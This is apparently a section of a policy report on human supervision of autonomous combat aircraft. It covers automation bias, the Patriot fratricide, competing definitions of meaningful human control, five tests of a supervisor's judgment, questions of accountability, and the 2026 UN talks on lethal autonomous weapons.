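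The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show supervisors the software's confidence and reasons. The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for a missile, so a confidence score might have been high and made matters worse. A short list of reasons could have been more useful if it had told the crew that the criteria were generic and that nobody had loaded one set of identification codes. But more information isn't always better. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, a display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them produced the worst results. Participants tried to perfect the whole schedule and became overwhelmed.

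The display also has to make clear what an order will do. Ruff and Calhoun found that people worked faster when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation, and a follow-up experiment provided further evidence that mixing levels led people to misjudge which setting was active. By Hawley's account, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready made this kind of mistake. A CCA that needs approval for each shot in one area but has advance permission in another would make such mistakes more likely. Commanders could reduce the risk by keeping the same approval rule for a whole mission.

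Training with deliberate machine errors is promising but less well tested. Hawley reported in 2007 that, after the 2003 shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events didn't follow the script. He also thought the training was still too short, so the mistakes may reflect incomplete reform more than a flaw in the idea.

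In a CCA simulator, instructors could mislabel one contact in fifty and record how often pilots noticed. They would also need to count how often pilots rejected a correct label, because too many planted errors could teach pilots to distrust software that is usually right. The Air Force could then calculate an error rate for pilot and software together, which is more useful than the software's accuracy alone.

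The findings on workload support capping the number of simultaneous requests, though direct tests of a cap are hard to find. Dunlap's team tried up to eight drones and limited its final design to four. In the opening example, a limit of two requests would double the time for each decision to about 33 seconds, but the other two targets might escape or shoot first. Someone also has to decide which two requests the pilot sees. If software ranks them, it could wrongly rate a contact as urgent and push a real threat off the screen.

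## When does a supervisor's judgment count as meaningful?

The US Air Force promises that a human will always make the decision to fire. A pilot who looks at a mislabelled contact for four seconds and approves the shot has made that decision, but it is less clear that the pilot was in control. Supporters of "meaningful human control" argue that a person also needs the knowledge, time and power to decide on a use of force, and must be accountable for the result.

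### Control or judgment?

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, in a paper on British policy that called for such control over individual attacks. The word "individual" mattered because a general who approves a whole air campaign also controls the weapons in some sense. In a memorandum later that year, the group asked for enough information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. By 2016 it had added predictable technology and the chance to intervene in time. It also argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not really in control.

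Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) moved the focus from the person to the technology. A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that triggers a machine's attack. For a CCA, it might be a certain radar signature combined with no reply to a friend-or-foe signal. A supervisor who knows the profile can consider what else might fit it, such as a friendly fighter with a broken transponder.

The US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 and is a few months older than "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" suggests a minimum for every weapon, while "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. "Control" also covers what happens after the decision. A pilot who thinks hard about an area and a target type, then loses the radio link, has exercised judgment but can't control what the CCA does next.

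American diplomats defend this difference. At the UN talks in March 2026, they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They argue, among other things, that too much attention to technical control can obscure the duty of commanders and operators to answer for lethal decisions. This is a fair point about responsibility, but good faith is a low standard for someone with poor information, and the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 almost certainly met it.

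### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known theory of meaningful human control in 2018. They adapted an account of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

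Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A pilot may want to destroy enemy fighters and spare friendly ones. A CCA tracks those reasons only if it would hold fire when a friendly fighter appeared in place of an enemy one.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others could justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

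On this theory, pressing the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. The Patriot crew pressed the button, but the software's broad criteria did not respond to their reason for firing, which was to stop Iraqi missiles. Their training had not prepared them for misclassified aircraft, so they could not satisfy the tracing condition themselves. If a pilot who knows a CCA's limits orders it to attack one kind of radar in an empty desert, the attack might meet both conditions even after the CCA's link fails.

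BAE's simulated kill box does badly on tracking, because the order to engage "anything" left out the pilot's reasons for wanting particular aircraft destroyed.

The theory is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A commander might want a tanker protected above almost everything else, while the pilot supervising the CCA worries about an airliner nearby. The theory also sets no threshold for how reliably the aircraft has to respond. An air force that wanted to use it would need criteria that are easier to check.

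### Five tests

These accounts suggest five practical tests of a supervisor's judgment:

- Adequate information: the supervisor could discover that the software had labelled the target wrongly.
- Enough time: the supervisor can look at that information and think about it before the shot.
- Real power to refuse: a refusal stops the attack, and the supervisor can refuse without expecting punishment for it.
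- Predictable behaviour: the supervisor knows what the aircraft will do with the permission, including when something goes wrong.
- Clear responsibility: an identifiable person answers for the decision and had enough influence over it to make that fair.

Passing one test doesn't make up for failing another. For example, a pilot who has two minutes to decide but nothing to check the software's label against is still guessing whether the label is right.

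The table applies the tests to three supervisors. The swarm is imaginary and much larger than any planned CCA formation, but it shows what could happen if air forces kept assigning more aircraft to each supervisor.

| Test | Pilot with two CCAs, shot-by-shot approval | Pilot with six CCAs, pre-approved engagement | Supervisor of 100 aircraft, veto supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate information | Passes if the pilot has evidence from outside the CCAs | Depends on how well the pilot can forecast what will enter the area | Fails |
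| Enough time | Usually passes | Passes before the order, may fail after it | Fails |
| Real power to refuse | Passes | Passes before the order, then depends on the link | Fails for individual targets |
| Predictable behaviour | Passes if testers have checked the current software | Uncertain | Probably fails |
| Clear responsibility | Passes for the decision to fire | Passes if records show who set the limits | Fails in practice |

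The pilot with two CCAs is in the best position. If flying takes up half of a 67-second approach, the pilot has about 17 seconds to decide on each of two targets, and refusing takes no effort. The weak point is information, because a pilot who keeps the fighter's own radar off may have no independent view of the target, and two CCAs running the same software may make the same mistake. To pass this test, the pilot needs a report from another kind of sensor or at least a reliable list of friendly and civil flights.

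The pilot with six CCAs can take several minutes to choose an area, a target type and a time limit. But if each aircraft carries two missiles, that one decision can release twelve. Whether the pilot's judgment is meaningful depends mostly on how well it covers every shot, including the last. Predictability matters much more here because the pilot may not be able to correct unexpected behavior, and because the six aircraft will affect one another when they divide up targets. This arrangement can pass all five tests over a small, well-understood area, but it is unlikely to pass them over a large area in a fast-moving battle.

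The swarm's supervisor falls short mainly because there is too little time to judge each target. If twenty of the aircraft propose targets at once, each with a ten-second countdown, the supervisor has half a second per target. At fifteen seconds each, judging them all would take five minutes. A swarm should probably have a button that stops every attack, which would give the supervisor real power. But a supervisor who knew that three targets looked wrong could stop those attacks only by giving up the other seventeen. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that many supervisors would let all twenty continue.

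### Air and ground targets

Whether a supervisor's judgment counts as meaningful depends on the target. There are fewer objects to mistake for a target in the air than on the ground, and there are usually no bystanders near an enemy fighter. Controllers can sometimes close airspace to civil traffic, but they can't close a town to civilians. However, aircraft move so fast that information about them quickly goes out of date. At 900 kilometres an hour, an airliner covers 225 kilometres in fifteen minutes. A pilot who approves a fifteen-minute engagement therefore needs to know about traffic far outside the engagement area, including aircraft that aren't yet on the display.

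A mobile radar on the ground might move twelve kilometres in the same time, and a hospital doesn't move. The supervisor can often study the area for hours beforehand, so the time test is easier to pass. The information test is harder, because the lawfulness of the attack depends on who is near the radar, and people can arrive after the supervisor has looked. A CCA that correctly recognises the radar could still attack unlawfully if a refugee convoy has stopped beside the radar.

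Pre-approval is therefore easiest to justify when the targets are fighters in closed airspace over the sea, or isolated military equipment in a place where civilians are unlikely to appear. Near a civil air route or a town, each shot seems to need its own approval, and for ground targets the supervisor also needs a recent view of the surroundings.

### The case for judging in advance

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued in a 2015 primer on meaningful human control that any standard should start from how people already use weapons. Bomber crews in the Second World War often had little idea where their bombs would land, and some weapons have homed in on targets by themselves since then. If the standard required more control than soldiers have ever had, it would rule out many existing weapons, including precise ones that reduce civilian harm.

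"Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems," a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful. It also proposed that designers, testers and trainers should make effective control possible. A pilot could meet the two conditions for operators before launch. In a 2025 War on the Rocks article on myths about autonomous weapons, Horowitz argued that a policy can require human judgment without requiring a human in the loop.

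Several governments take a similar view. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgment through system design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, doubting that anyone could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds.

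The law gives this position some support. Attackers have a duty to verify their targets, and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that an operator who preselects the target can complete that whole duty before deploying the weapon. It is much harder to see how a pilot who authorises attacks on any radar of a given model can verify a particular radar that nobody has found yet.

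The comparison with missiles works well for shot-by-shot approval and for named targets, but less well when the software looks for a type of target. An AIM-120 flies for perhaps a minute towards a target that a pilot has chosen, and its seeker searches a small part of the sky. A CCA that patrols a large area for fifteen minutes can encounter many more things its pilot did not foresee.

Some existing weapons resemble that last case. Sari (2026), a legal paper on target selection, lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radars, among systems that can attack without operator input during the engagement. Their use shows that armed forces accept some attacks of this kind, but not that the people who launched them always knew enough about what the weapons would find.

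### What the Red Cross would limit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is closer to this position than its reputation suggests. Its delegate told the UN talks that the law of war requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A pilot could partly control those effects in advance.

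The ICRC, by contrast, wants binding limits to make the forecast reliable. Since 2021 it has called for limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. In 2026 its delegate described measures of this kind in the draft UN text as a minimum that states could not treat as optional, but acknowledged that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Canada's delegate replied that the measures should depend on the context and that states were not obliged to apply all of them.

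The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents a person. This would rule out a CCA that targets soldiers on foot, but probably not one that targets fighters, because that profile describes an aircraft, even though the aircraft has a pilot.

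The other proposed rule would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with objects that are military only because of how someone is using them, such as a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and passengers in the afternoon. A target profile can't easily describe how a bus is being used on a given day. This rule would suit air-to-air combat, since a fighter is always military. It would rule out much of what a CCA might attack on the ground, including ordinary lorries and bridges, unless a person selected each one.

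US diplomats argue that no fixed limit suits every battle. The limits also protect civilians better than they protect friendly crews. A friendly fighter is a military object too, so the rule on military objectives would not stop a CCA from mistaking it for an enemy. Preventing that mistake depends on reliable identification, which the ICRC also wants testers to check in realistic and variable conditions.

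Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, goes further than the ICRC's legal argument. It wants states to reject "the automation of killing" and adopt prohibitions and positive obligations to keep meaningful human control. Its moral objection would remain even if software identified targets better than people do. The objection is strongest when the target is a person, weaker when a CCA shoots at an uncrewed aircraft, and somewhere in between when the target is a crewed fighter.

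The opposite worry is that flexible standards may mean little under pressure. The Lieber Institute article, by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, sets out the US case sympathetically but also cites accounts from Gaza that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by the Lavender system, often acting as a rubber stamp. Lavender listed people as suspected fighters and did not track aircraft, so it is a poor guide to a CCA's accuracy. It is more relevant as a warning about volume, because a pilot facing many proposals would have a similar amount of time or less for each.

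### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with confusing readings. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had made those mistakes more likely.

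If a collaborative combat aircraft's software labels an airliner as a bomber and the supervising pilot approves the shot after eight seconds, the record will show a human decision. But it may not show that the display left out the weak evidence behind the label, or that a planner had given the pilot too many aircraft to supervise.

The best reply to Elish is that people who hold power in a system can share the blame, and investigators can identify them. Australia's rule that an "Accountable Officer" must answer for each stage of a system's life could help. So would a record of what the pilot saw, how long the pilot had to decide and how many other requests were waiting. These measures would make it harder to punish a careful pilot for somebody else's choices, without excusing carelessness.

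In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued more radically that using truly autonomous weapons would be unethical. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, he reasoned, and these weapons leave no suitable candidate. In his view, the programmers can't fairly be held responsible for choices they couldn't predict, especially if the machine learns after they have finished with it. The commander didn't control those choices either, and the machine can't be responsible because punishing it would make no sense.

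But commanders accept responsibility for other risks they can't fully control, such as an artillery shell that misses. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons can be shared among the people who build them and the commanders who decide where and how to use them. Sparrow had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that if the weapon's choices are really its own, treating it like an inaccurate shell just assigns the blame to whoever is nearest. Elish makes a similar complaint.

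How serious this problem is for CCAs depends on how predictable they are. Sparrow was writing about machines much more independent than a CCA that engineers test and update, and that looks for a listed type of fighter. An officer who sends that aircraft into a crowded air route can reasonably take the blame for a predictable mistake. Elish's concern seems more urgent, because if a human decides on every release, there will always be someone to blame after an accident, whether or not that person's decision passed the other four tests.

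### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. In 2023 they asked the group to agree on elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

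According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, the two main subjects of debate in 2025 were how to describe the weapons and the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Support for a treaty was growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states endorsing the draft as a basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

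The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. During that final session, the chair had proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously. The chair later used the new wording to describe the adopted text.

The text gave neither side everything it wanted. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for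 Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text incomplete but a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

Those negotiations were supposed to begin after the CCW's review conference in November. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), Peru's ambassador had proposed a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

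The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), at about two in the morning delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.

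Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. The last sessions were closed, so the account of who objected to which word depends partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But either country can still block a binding rule in the CCW. States that want one sooner would have to negotiate it elsewhere, probably without several of the countries building CCAs.

### What the September text would mean for a CCA

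The September report is not binding, but it is the most detailed description of these weapons that the CCW's members have accepted by consensus. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

According to an automated United Nations transcript, the chair said before the report was adopted that the group understood this paragraph to apply based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The text also distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets. If the people planning the attack have picked out a particular formation, they have determined the targets themselves, but a system falls within the description if they give it a category and it decides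 which objects to attack.

The distinction between a group and a class is almost the same as the one in US policy. BAE's kill box seems to fit the description, because the CCAs decide which objects to attack.

The emphasis on capability could make a bigger difference, because the US defines a semi-autonomous weapon partly by what its designers intend. Under the chair's reading, a CCA whose software could choose and attack a target by itself might count as autonomous even if its pilots had orders to approve every shot. The Air Force could argue more strongly that the aircraft lacked this capability if a lock physically prevented weapon release without a pilot's approval.

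A CCA could fit the description and still be legal. The chair's summary of the report includes a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to make the weapon's effects understandable. Turkey, whose Kizilelma has already shot down a target, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text allows autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised in advance. It also said that references to control do not require constant direct human control. On that reading, a pilot could still approve a fifteen-minute hunt for radars if the pilot could anticipate its effects well enough to comply with the law.

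The text could also reach beyond the aircraft. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argued that "operating together" is looser than the "functionally integrated" of earlier drafts. If an E-7's radar finds a target, software on the ground identifies it and a CCA fires, all three might be parts of one weapon system. States bound by treaty to review new weapons might then also have to review the radar and the software, although Sari thinks it unclear whether the drafters intended this. Reviewing the parts together would be an advantage, but the review could become unmanageable because the parts of a networked force may change from one shot to the next.
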